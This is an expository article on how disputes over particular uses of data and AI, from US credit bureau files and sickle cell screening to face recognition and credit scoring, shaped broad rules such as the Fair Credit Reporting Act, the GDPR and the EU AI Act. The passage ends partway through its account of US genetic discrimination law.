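# How controversies over particular uses of AI shape broad AI regulation

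## What counts as a spillover from a narrow use to a broad rule

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws and official rules on how people build, sell and use software that predicts, sorts, recommends or generates content. Some of these rules concern a single task, such as matching a face on camera to a police photograph. Others cover many tasks or the technology as a whole. The best-known broad rule is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024. Such broad rules are recent, but disputes over particular uses of personal data and algorithms go back at least to the 1960s, when Americans argued over what credit bureaus kept in their files. Later disputes concerned genetic tests, police risk scores, face recognition, hiring software and chatbots. Judging how far these disputes caused or shaped the broad rules requires some definitions.

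A *narrow use* applies data or AI to one kind of decision or task, such as scoring borrowers. A *broad rule* is a law or regulation that covers many uses, many sectors or a whole technology. A *regulatory spillover* occurs when a controversy over a narrow use affects whether a broad rule exists, when it arrives or what it contains.

A clear example comes from the chemical industry. In 1976 an accident at a small plant at Seveso, in northern Italy, exposed residents to the highest levels of the dioxin TCDD ever recorded in a residential population. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, credits the disaster with giving a fundamental push to the European directive named after the town. Although the accident involved one plant and one poison, the directive covers any industry that handles large quantities of dangerous substances.

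Many controversies over a particular use of AI do not lead to broad rules. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, to see which face the site's cropping algorithm would keep. It kept McConnell's both times. The post spread around the world, and Twitter stopped using any algorithm to crop images. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) rightly treats the episode as a way for the public to take part in the design of AI. But the change it describes was to one company's product, and it reports no new law, so the episode does not count as a regulatory spillover.

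### Why some controversies reach the statute book

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published the standard account of how issues become laws, which Signé (2026) summarises in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*. Kingdon described three "streams" that run through government more or less independently: problems that officials recognise as theirs to solve, proposals that experts and analysts refine whether or not anyone has asked for them, and politics (elections, interest groups and the public mood). A law becomes possible when the three meet in a brief *policy window*, often with the help of advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs.

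A problem, a workable proposal and a willing majority must all be present at the same time. If a scandal breaks and nobody has a workable proposal, attention may fade before anyone drafts one. A proposal that the majority opposes will fail, and a willing majority with no pressing problem will spend its time on something else. Spillovers are possible because proposals can exist independently of the problems they are later used to address. Kingdon built on an older model of organisations, by Cohen, March and Olsen, in which people who already have a solution look for problems to apply it to. A measure drafted for credit files can therefore go unused until a dispute about hiring arises.

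Kingdon called a shock that pushes a problem forward a *focusing event*. Thomas Birkland (2018) considers this idea too broad. His narrower version dates from the 1990s, when he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) restate his criteria in *During Disaster*. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm to an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at practically the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

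Most high-profile events change policy little. DeLeo and colleagues note that a window for policy change tends to open when experience of the same problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom produce legislation, because each side promotes its own account of the cause. Birkland finds that an event is more likely to change policy when its causes and harms are clear and organised groups are ready to use it. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

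Two complications arise with data and AI. First, many of the harms are slow and scattered. A scoring model that misjudges applicants for ten years causes no single disaster, and is closer to what DeLeo and colleagues call an indicator, a measure that worsens over time. The sudden event is often a publication, when a journalist or researcher makes the pattern visible. Second, the influence of public concern may depend on its subject. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media leads congressional attention on economic issues but not on ethical ones. Disputes about fairness and privacy, which make up a large share of AI controversies, may therefore need more than public anger to move federal legislators.

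A controversy may also get a bill onto the agenda without determining its contents. Later versions of Kingdon's theory distinguish the window when a proposal reaches the agenda from the window when legislators bargain over its adoption, and different people dominate each.

### Four ways a controversy carries over

*Borrowed text* is a legal device written for one use that drafters copy into a rule for others. One example is a lender's duty to tell a rejected applicant about the report behind the refusal. Copying saves work and lends the new rule the respectability of the old one, but it also brings in the old rule's assumptions. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) makes this argument about risk regulation, meaning rules that require companies to assess and reduce dangers in advance. The paper calls risk regulation a legal transplant that arrives with "policy baggage". Risk regulation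 tends to look for ways to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom for reasons not to use it at all. It deals badly with harms that are hard to count, and it rarely compensates anyone. It also has several possible origins, from American environmental law to corporate risk management, so a rule's effect depends partly on which of these its drafters copied.

A *listed use* is a use that a broad law names as banned or high-risk because it was controversial when the law was drafted. The AI Act gained one in June 2026, when the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" tools, which produce fake sexual images of real people. The ban was part of a package of amendments that passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Such a list reflects the disputes of its time, but its drafters may have wanted a broad law anyway,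 in which case the controversy only added an item to the list.

People and organizations can also carry over from a fight about one use to a broader campaign. Campaigners keep their lawyers, press contacts and model bills when the first fight ends, and an agency set up for one problem has staff who can take on another. Advocates may also move an issue from a city council to a state legislature, or from a legislature to a court, which political scientists call venue shopping. They tend to present an event as an example of something larger, a pattern that the abstract of *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes for policy campaigns generally. Experimenters have studied whether the public similarly generalizes from one AI failure to AI as a whole. This kind of spillover is the hardest to detect in the text of a statute, so the evidence for it is in the names of sponsors,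 witnesses and funders.

*Backlash* works in the opposite direction, when organised opposition to one rule spreads to other rules grouped with it. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act may be an example, since the package that banned nudifier tools also postponed the duties on high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, says the package was discussed in terms of simplification, burden reduction and competitiveness. She agrees that the Act overregulates, and thinks the changes only bought time. Because the postponement covers the whole list of high-risk uses, objections to the burden on one use could delay protection in all the others.

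However, the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* attributes the need for more time to the European standards bodies missing their August 2025 deadline, which left companies without the technical specifications they needed. Both explanations may be right, and some delay would probably have happened even without a backlash.

### A test in four questions

Whether a given case is a spillover turns on four questions.

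One sign of a spillover is that the drafters cited the controversy. In EU law, they would do so in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles. Recitals do not bind on their own, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that courts read the articles in light of them. For American statutes, the equivalent sources are legislative findings, committee reports and sponsors' speeches. A citation is good but not conclusive evidence, since advocates who already wanted the law may cite a recent scandal to support it. The lack of a citation is even weaker evidence that the controversy had no influence. For example, Recital 1 of the AI Act, in the text that the Council of the EU (2024) adopted, gives the Act's purpose as improving the internal market and does not mention the controversy over face recognition.

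Similarities between the text of a narrow rule and a broad rule are better evidence when they are specific. Nearly every AI law calls for transparency, so a shared demand for it is not evidence of a spillover. A shared duty to give a rejected person the main reasons for the refusal is stronger evidence, and shared wording is stronger still.

Comparing progress on a bill before and after an event shows whether the event changed the bill's timing. The Exxon Valdez case is strong evidence of such a change because a stalled bill suddenly moved after the spill.

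The hardest of the four questions is whether the rule would have come anyway, and the answer is usually a judgment. Earlier drafts of the rule help, as do comparisons with places that passed a similar rule without the controversy, or had the controversy and passed nothing. A deadlock over oil spills implies that proposals were already before Congress when the tanker ran aground, so the spill probably explains the timing of the Act much better than its ideas.

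A case can be a spillover without meeting all four criteria. For example, a law that would have passed anyway may still have taken a clause from an earlier dispute, which is a modest spillover in content.

### What incident counts can show

Lupo's study is one of the few that compare data on AI incidents with the text of a law. He first reviewed the history of other technologies. By 1966, about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, and regulators who had focused on roads and drivers began to require cars that protect people in a crash. After the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy ministry to a separate safety regulator.

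For AI, he compared 108 ethics guidelines he had coded by hand for an earlier paper, the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and three public databases of AI incidents, which held 430, 871 and 2,052 entries. All three databases rely on media reports that volunteers submit and the host organisations check.

The overlap he found is real but patchy. Outside the technology industry, government had the most incidents in one database, with over a fifth of the total, and policing accounted for 39.8% of the government cases. The Commission's proposal listed many police uses as high-risk, but it was just as strict about courts, which accounted for only 5.6%. Self-driving vehicles made up 8.72% of incidents in another database but do not appear in his table of the proposal's high-risk uses, partly because EU law deals with AI in vehicles and other regulated products separately.

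COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether a convict will reoffend, and critics accused it of racial bias. Lupo thinks it plausible that publicity about COMPAS encouraged the Commission to list criminal risk assessment as high-risk, but he adds that his paper cannot establish how much such incidents influenced the Commission.

Lupo's method could not have settled it. Two of the databases run to 2022, but an incident that came to light after April 2021 cannot have shaped a text from that month. Press coverage also affects both the counts and the list. A widely reported failure produces more database entries and more political pressure, so a match between the two may reflect what newspapers cover. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (2023) points out that the databases also count different things, since some collect "incidents" and others add "issues". For his historical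 examples, Lupo chose accidents that led to rules and left out those that did not. At best, the study is evidence on whether the text matches, and only at the level of broad categories. Answering the other three questions requires drafting records and dates.

### The EU AI Act in outline

Several of the disputes end in the AI Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Kaminski describes the draft as built on product-safety law. Duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so they are heavy for a program that sorts job applications and almost nonexistent for one that sorts spam.

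At the top are banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, among them social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, scraping the internet indiscriminately for faces, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. Live face recognition by police in public places is also on the list, with exceptions. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, applies from 2 December 2026. (*Digital Omnibus on AI* counts it as two, which makes ten.)

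The next category is high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The others have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Providers must manage risks, use representative data, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and assess the system's conformity before selling it. Public bodies and some private users must also study the effect on fundamental rights. The Commission can revise Annex III without a new act of Parliament, so it is comparatively easy to add an entry after a later controversy.

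None of the main high-risk duties applies yet. The 2026 amendments delayed them by 16 months for Annex III uses, to December 2027, and by a year for products, to August 2028.

The tier below high-risk carries transparency duties, under which people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The Act places few obligations on everything else.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single intended purpose, so they fit badly into a scheme based on intended purposes. Legislators added separate duties for them while negotiating the EU AI Act. Developers must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then also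 evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

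## Credit bureaus: from consumer files to data protection and automated decisions

The American dispute over credit files grew out of a dispute over a government database. In the mid-1960s federal officials proposed a central data centre through which agencies such as the tax authority and the Census Bureau would share statistical information, and in 1966 a committee of the House of Representatives held hearings on it. The plan failed, but according to Lauer's *Database Panic*, the hearings also revealed a more startling fact: private credit bureaus already ran databases on the American public. Credit Data Corporation had opened the first computerised bureau in Los Angeles in 1965, and its larger competitors were hurrying to catch up. In 1968 the House subcommittee on invasion of privacy turned to commercial credit bureaus.

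Credit bureaus sell reports on individuals to lenders, insurers and employers. According to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, they had files on more than 110 million people and in 1967 issued over 97 million reports. Most of the material concerned debts, payments and court records, but some described people's habits, character and morals, which investigators learned about by talking to neighbours and colleagues.

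Beattie's July 1971 newspaper article, *U.S. moves to curb prying*, describes what such a report could do. Two women needed an insurance policy to cover a business deal. The Retail Credit Company of Atlanta, the largest firm in the trade, told the insurer of "severe criticism of the morals of both women" and of lesbian activities. Its investigator had heard this from neighbours, none of whom claimed to have seen anything. The insurer refused the policy, and the women had no way to find out why. The article also gives the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's explanation for such poor reports: investigators spent about 40 minutes on each, including travel and typing, and those who wanted the firm to think well of them had to file a certain share of unfavourable ones, at one time 8% for life insurance.

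The nearest thing to a focusing event was a CBS News programme in March 1969. CBS had invented a company, rented a mailbox for it, and asked twenty bureaus for reports on people picked at random from telephone books. Ten bureaus sent the reports without further questions. The programme cut between these scenes and an interview in which the head of the bureaus' trade association said that only legitimate lenders could obtain reports. The broadcast was sudden and embarrassing, but committees in both chambers of Congress had taken up credit bureaus in 1968, so it probably sped up legislation rather than starting it.

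### The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the notice of refusal

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in October 1970, after senators attached it to a bill about bank records and secret foreign accounts shortly before adjournment. Some members of the House resented the tactic. Senator William Proxmire, the act's main sponsor, had a finished proposal and found a bill that was going to pass anyway, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

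The central device in the Act is the *adverse action notice*. If a credit report led a lender, insurer or employer to turn someone down, or to charge them more for credit or insurance, the company had to tell them and give the name and address of the agency that supplied the report. The person could then learn from the agency the "nature and substance" of the file, apart from medical information, and who had recently received it. If the person disputed an entry, the agency had to investigate again and delete whatever it could not verify. A person who still disagreed could add a short statement to the file. Most unfavourable entries had to be removed after seven years. All of this depended on the notice, because people who did not know that a report had hurt them had no reason to ask for it.

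Proxmire told the Senate that consumers would learn why they had been turned down, but the text required the notice to state only the refusal and the source of the report. Agencies could also withhold the names of the people their investigators had interviewed. Beattie saw at once that an agency required to check a rumour would probably go back to the neighbour who had started it.

The Act also gave no official the job of deciding what belonged in a file. A House version of the bill would have had the Federal Reserve Board review the agencies' forms and judge whether the information was relevant to its purpose and whether it intruded too far on privacy. In a draft reply attached to *Request for Board's report on Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Cardon, 1970), the Board objected that it would have to examine an almost unlimited number of situations and had virtually no contact with the agencies.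 The final Act mentions relevancy in its statement of purpose but does not provide for such a review. It gave enforcement mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Congress later strengthened the Act, for example by giving credit bureaus 30 days to settle disputes and by placing duties on the companies that supply their data. Even so, according to a 2013 FTC study, a fifth of consumers had a mistake in one or more of their three credit reports (FTC, 2020). A system of notice and correction depends on individuals using it, and many errors evidently go uncorrected.

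The duty to give reasons came from a different controversy, over lenders who refused credit to women or discounted a wife's income. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lending discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and entitled rejected applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. American law therefore contains two kinds of notice: one directs people to the data behind a decision, and the other explains the decision. Later drafters could draw on both, including those who wrote Colorado's duty to notify people of automated decisions.

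### From credit files to the Privacy Act

In July 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the founding text of American data protection. In the chapter *Safeguards for Privacy*, the committee concluded that existing law could not protect people against computerised records. It reasoned that courts decide only the cases brought to them and that few people sue. People may never discover that a record was behind their difficulties, and the committee noted that this was one reason for the adverse action notice. It also observed that private organisations typically faced no statutory requirements on their record-keeping, but in a footnote it called the Fair Credit Reporting Act "a notable exception".

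The committee proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles:

- No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what is in their record and how it is used.
- They must be able to stop information that they gave for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- They must be able to correct their record.
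- Whoever keeps records must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

The record shows that the committee knew the Act and treated it as a precedent, but the claim that it took its principles from the Act is only an inference. Access, correction and accuracy all have counterparts in the 1970 law, but almost anyone who had read about the credit bureaus would have asked for them. The principle of consent to new uses goes further than the Act, which let agencies sell reports without consent for any purpose it permitted. A British government committee under Kenneth Younger had published a similar list in 1972. The credit law showed that such rules were workable, but the committee might well have reached the same principles without it.

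The committee rejected a single federal agency that would license all automated systems holding personal data, mainly because the systems differed in purpose, scale and setting, and their possible harms came as much from those differences as from the use of computers. The committee also thought such an agency would be complicated and costly and might delay useful applications, and it doubted that the public would support one. It preferred legal duties that individuals could enforce in court, with punitive damages and class actions. It did not object to regulators for particular sectors, and named credit reporting as a field that already had this arrangement. The argument would apply to AI with few changes, since an AI licensing body would also face systems with little in common except the technology.

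The link from the committee to the Privacy Act of 1974 is much better documented. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) describes the 1973 report as "reflecting major provisions" of the bill and reprints the five principles. The senators also kept the committee's label, saying that the bill gave federal agencies a "Code of Fair Information Practices". *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) matches each principle to a provision of the final law. For instance, the principle against secrecy became a duty to publish an annual notice of every system of records.

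The senators also cited hearings on abuses in the credit reporting industry to support the bill, which links it directly to the credit dispute. But those hearings appear in a long list that also includes hearings on insurance files and the government's own data banks. The list ends with the Watergate investigation, which had revealed improper access to personal files. Watergate explains why the bill passed in 1974 better than the credit dispute does.

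The controversy over private companies' files contributed to a general privacy law, but the final Act did not apply to private companies. The bill's original title covered federal agencies, state and local governments "and other organizations". The version that the Senate committee approved regulated the federal executive and set up a commission to investigate complaints and study everyone else. In the final Act, the commission could only study and advise.

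### The French rule on automated decisions

Fair information practices also spread abroad. In *Fair Information Practices*, Gellman (2025) describes them as the policy underlying many national privacy laws and dates international agreement on them to the late 1970s. Europe's rule on automated decisions came from a different source.

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government project called SAFARI, which would have connected the state's files on every citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led to a data protection law in 1978. One of its articles prohibited decisions based entirely on automated processing. The government's 1976 draft applied the prohibition to courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private companies (Djeffal 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*).

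The SAFARI scandal was about linking files and involved no automated decisions. It explains why France legislated when it did, but the idea of regulating them came from elsewhere. The parliamentary report that Djeffal cites discussed "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". German data protection laws of the same decade had no rule on automated decisions, and neither did the Council of Europe's 1981 convention on data protection.

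The rule reached the rest of the EU through the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on a machine's evaluation of personal aspects "such as his performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, conduct". *Minding the machine* (Bygrave 2000) quotes the Commission's two reasons. People would lose influence over decisions that institutions based on a "data shadow", and officials would trust a result that looked objective and give up their own responsibility. Djeffal points out that the Commission was describing a problem that might arise in future. Credit was therefore an example in Article 15, chosen because computers already helped to rate borrowers, and this history shows no sign of a European credit scandal behind it.

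Article 15 had little practical force. Bygrave noted that member states could leave it to each person to invoke the right, and that a successful objection obliged the company only to review its criteria, not to change them. It was also unclear how much human involvement exempted a decision from the rule. Bygrave argued that a decision is still automated if a person signs it without actively assessing the result.

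Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept the directive's structure. A company may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects solely by automated means unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* (Cotogni, 2024) explains that the directive let people put their point of view, and that the GDPR also lets them demand human intervention, contest the decision and ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The article no longer mentions creditworthiness, but the recital that explains it gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as its first example.

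### How the Court applied the rule to a credit score

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a person whom the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data and the logic behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the lenders made the decisions.

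If that was right, Article 22 left a gap, because the bureau would produce the score without taking a decision, and the lender would decide without knowing how the score was produced. The data protection authority of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ sued the authority, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself count as an automated decision.

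In its judgment of December 2023 the Court considered the conditions of Article 22 in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's ability to pay. The calculation was automated, and it was plainly profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated evaluation of personal aspects. The remaining question was whether the score significantly affected the person. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. They held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself has the significant effect, so the bureau makes an automated decision by calculating it. They supported this reading by pointing to the gap described above, since otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation.

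The Court also settled the old question of whether people must invoke Article 22 to be protected by it. In a passage that Cotogni quotes, it held that the article contains "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not they object. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. A German statute on scoring was the obvious basis for one, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was compatible with EU law, and the Court left it to that court to decide.

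Credit bureaus may still score people under the ruling if an exception covers them and they provide the safeguards. The rule may not apply if a lender gives the score only modest weight, but it remains unclear how much weight counts as relying "strongly" on a score. The reasoning extends beyond credit, because any company that sells scores on which its customers rely heavily, for instance to choose tenants, could be in SCHUFA's position.

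*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025, concerned what people must be told about automated credit decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the company had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the dispute over how to enforce that finding reached the Court. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

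The Court ruled that a company that wants to keep its method secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then decides, case by case, how to balance the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. National law may not rule out access whenever a business secret is at stake.

In 2025, European law came to require something close to what American lenders have had to give applicants since 1976, an understandable explanation of why they were refused credit. The European requirement developed separately and is broader, because it covers automated decisions in any sector.

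In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this rule as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would move away from a general ban on automated decisions. Turki (2026) describes the main change in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. At present, a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract can be weakened if a human could have taken the decision equally well. Under the proposal, that would no longer be enough by itself to reject the claim. Uber had lost a Dutch case over the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed test to the company and concluded that its position would have been stronger.

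The other EU institutions have been less enthusiastic about changing Article 22. An early compromise text among the member states dropped the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations must wait until Parliament agrees its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Article 22 and the two judgments continue to apply until the negotiations finish.

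### Credit scoring and social scoring in the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The recital explains that a score can determine access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and that it can repeat old patterns of discrimination. It mentions no particular scandal. Credit was probably included because it had become a standard example of a consequential automated decision, since the 1995 directive already mentioned creditworthiness. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for credit scoring, among other uses (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*), so for now a rejected borrower in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

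The most widely reported dispute over a credit algorithm in those years concerned the Apple Card in the United States. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the card had given him twenty times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap in his household. Within days the New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department later reported that it had found no discrimination.

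In March 2021, after examining data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, the department reported that it had found no violation of fair lending law, either through intentional discrimination or through a rule that disadvantaged women in practice. It explained that spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories, for example if one has only been an authorised user on the other's cards. But it criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, and its superintendent called for stronger and more modern rules on credit scoring.

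So a controversy can put a use of AI on the agenda even when the accusation fails. The complaint was believable because the couples could see two numbers and could not get a satisfactory reason for the difference, the situation that the 1976 requirement to give reasons was meant to prevent. But it is hard to find a broad rule that the dispute produced. The AI Act's recitals do not mention it, and credit scoring would very probably have been on the European list without it.

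The ban on *social scoring* looks like a stronger case of spillover, from reports about China. The Act prohibits systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan for a "social credit system", and Western newspapers later described a single score for every citizen, calculated by computer from purchases, friendships and traffic offences.

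Most of this was wrong. Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar who translates Chinese law, was among the researchers who pointed out that China had a collection of separate programmes rather than any such national score. The best known blacklisted people who had ignored court judgments and barred them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Such blacklists did not need AI. Some towns experimented with points for residents, and the company behind the Alipay app ran a commercial score. The confusion arose partly because the Chinese word for credit also means trustworthiness.

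The ban resembles the reports. Its clause on unrelated contexts fits the story of the shopper who cannot board a train, and the ban entered European policy when such stories were common. In 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI warned against scoring citizens and then recommended a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. But the recital does not mention China, and the expert group gave schools and driving licences as its examples of limited scoring already in use.

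Later drafting also moved the ban away from the Chinese model. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied only to public authorities and those acting for them, which suited a ban on state surveillance. Legislators extended it to private companies, which brought it closer to credit again. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines treated ordinary credit scoring based on income and debts as lawful, but gave as an example of banned scoring a credit agency that judges housing loan applicants by unrelated personal characteristics. The reports on China probably explain the ban's name and why it is one of the few outright prohibitions. They explain its content less well, since it would have covered the Retail Credit Company's report on the two women if software had turned the neighbours' gossip into a score.

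## Genetic testing: from sickle cell screening to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act

Credit bureaus sold records of what people had done, whereas genetic tests raised the fear that employers or insurers would turn away healthy people because of an illness they might never develop. In the United States, this fear had a basis in the screening of African Americans for sickle cell anaemia.

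About one in 500 African Americans has sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease caused by two copies of the sickle cell gene. One in ten or twelve has a single copy, called sickle cell trait, and is usually healthy. Between 1970 and 1972 twelve states and the District of Columbia made testing compulsory, as Markel recounts in *Scientific Advances and Social Risks*. African American advocacy groups had pressed for screening, according to *Newborn Screening for SCD in the USA and Canada*, so the laws were partly a response to demands from the community they later harmed.

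The sickle cell screening laws had little medical purpose. Doctors had no cure and, until 1978, no safe prenatal test, and most people with the disease already knew they had it. Screening therefore mainly found carriers, and one test in use could not distinguish carriers from people with the disease. In a 1974 survey of 160 physicians, one in seven thought carrying the trait was itself a disease. New York required a test before marriage for anyone "not of the Caucasian, Indian, or Oriental races". The laws generally did not provide for confidentiality or counselling.

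Insurers and employers turned away carriers of the sickle cell trait, and so did the US Air Force Academy. Four Navy recruits with the trait had died while training at altitude, and in 1970 the military restricted carriers from flying, diving and high-altitude parachuting. The evidence linking the trait to such deaths grew more doubtful, and in 1981 the Department of Defense told the services to drop the restrictions, according to *Genomic medicine in the military*. By then Stephen Pullens, a black cadet whom the Academy had forced to resign, had sued. He had already shown that he could work at high altitude, as Colorlines reported in *The Danger of Testing for Sickle Cell*.

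Congress reacted quickly to the state laws with the *National Sickle Cell Anemia Control Act* (1972), which offered federal money for screening only if participation was "wholly voluntary" and no other service depended on it. Grant applicants also had to keep test results confidential, according to notes in the U.S. Code. In 1976 Congress replaced the Act with a programme for genetic diseases in general but carried over the clause on voluntary participation unchanged, the U.S. Code records. Both laws governed only the programmes that did the testing, not employers or insurers who acted on the results.

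### Two workplace cases

In 1982 the *New York Times* reported that 59 large American companies planned to start genetic screening of their workers within five years, according to *Air Academy to Drop Its Ban on Applicants with Sickle Cell Gene* (2016), a summary of the newspaper's coverage. Few companies seem to have done so. When a research office of Congress surveyed the Fortune 500 in 1989, 12 of the 330 companies that replied said they were testing employees, according to a report by the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2007* (2007). Campaigners for a law had few cases to choose from and relied heavily on two.

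In 1995 seven current and former clerical and administrative workers sued Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research centre that the University of California runs for the federal government, on behalf of all staff. They alleged that the laboratory had secretly tested blood and urine from their medical examinations for syphilis, pregnancy and sickle cell trait, and that only black employees had received the sickle cell test. They did not allege that the laboratory had acted on the results or passed them on. A trial judge dismissed the case. On appeal, Judge Reinhardt (1998), in *Norman-Bloodsaw v. Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory*, called unauthorised testing "the most basic violation possible" of medical privacy. The appeals court revived the claims under the constitutional right to privacy and under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits race and sex discrimination at work, but rejected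 those under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA).

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, soon cited the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on genetic privacy at work. The parties settled in 1999, so no court ever decided whether the laboratory had broken the law, but the Senate committee's report stated that the court had found a violation of Title VII. Two of the three tests were not genetic, so the case is also an imperfect example for a law on genetic information.

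In the second case, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway tested workers who had reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful wrist condition, as a work injury. It was looking for a rare inherited nerve disorder whose symptoms, according to NHGRI's *Cases of Genetic Discrimination*, include carpal tunnel syndrome. The wife of one worker, Gary Avary, was a nurse and wondered why the company's medical examination required several vials of blood. After many inquiries, she learned that the examination might include genetic tests, and he refused to go. About 125 workers had reported the injury. When the regulator sued, the company had contacted 36 of them, drawn blood from 22 and finished testing 15, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication.

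The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, filed a petition against the railway in February 2001. It was the agency's first court action over genetic testing (EEOC, 2001), and the railway suspended the tests within days. The railway later agreed to pay up to $2.2 million and to stop genetic testing in required examinations, while denying that it had broken the law. The EEOC (2002) did not find that the railway had used the tests to screen workers out. The railway wanted to know whether the job had caused the workers' injuries. *Voluntary workplace genomic testing* describes a long-standing worry that employers might use such tests to escape liability for illnesses caused by work.

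### From the first bills to the Act of 2008

Federal bills first addressed genetic discrimination in 1993 and 1994, during the debate over President Clinton's health reform. Separate bills followed in the next Congress, as scientists came closer to sequencing the human genome. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 gave partial protection by barring employers' group health plans from excluding individual members because of genetic information. Insurers could still raise the premium for the whole group, and people who bought their own insurance had no such protection. In February 2000, Clinton issued an executive order banning genetic discrimination against federal employees.

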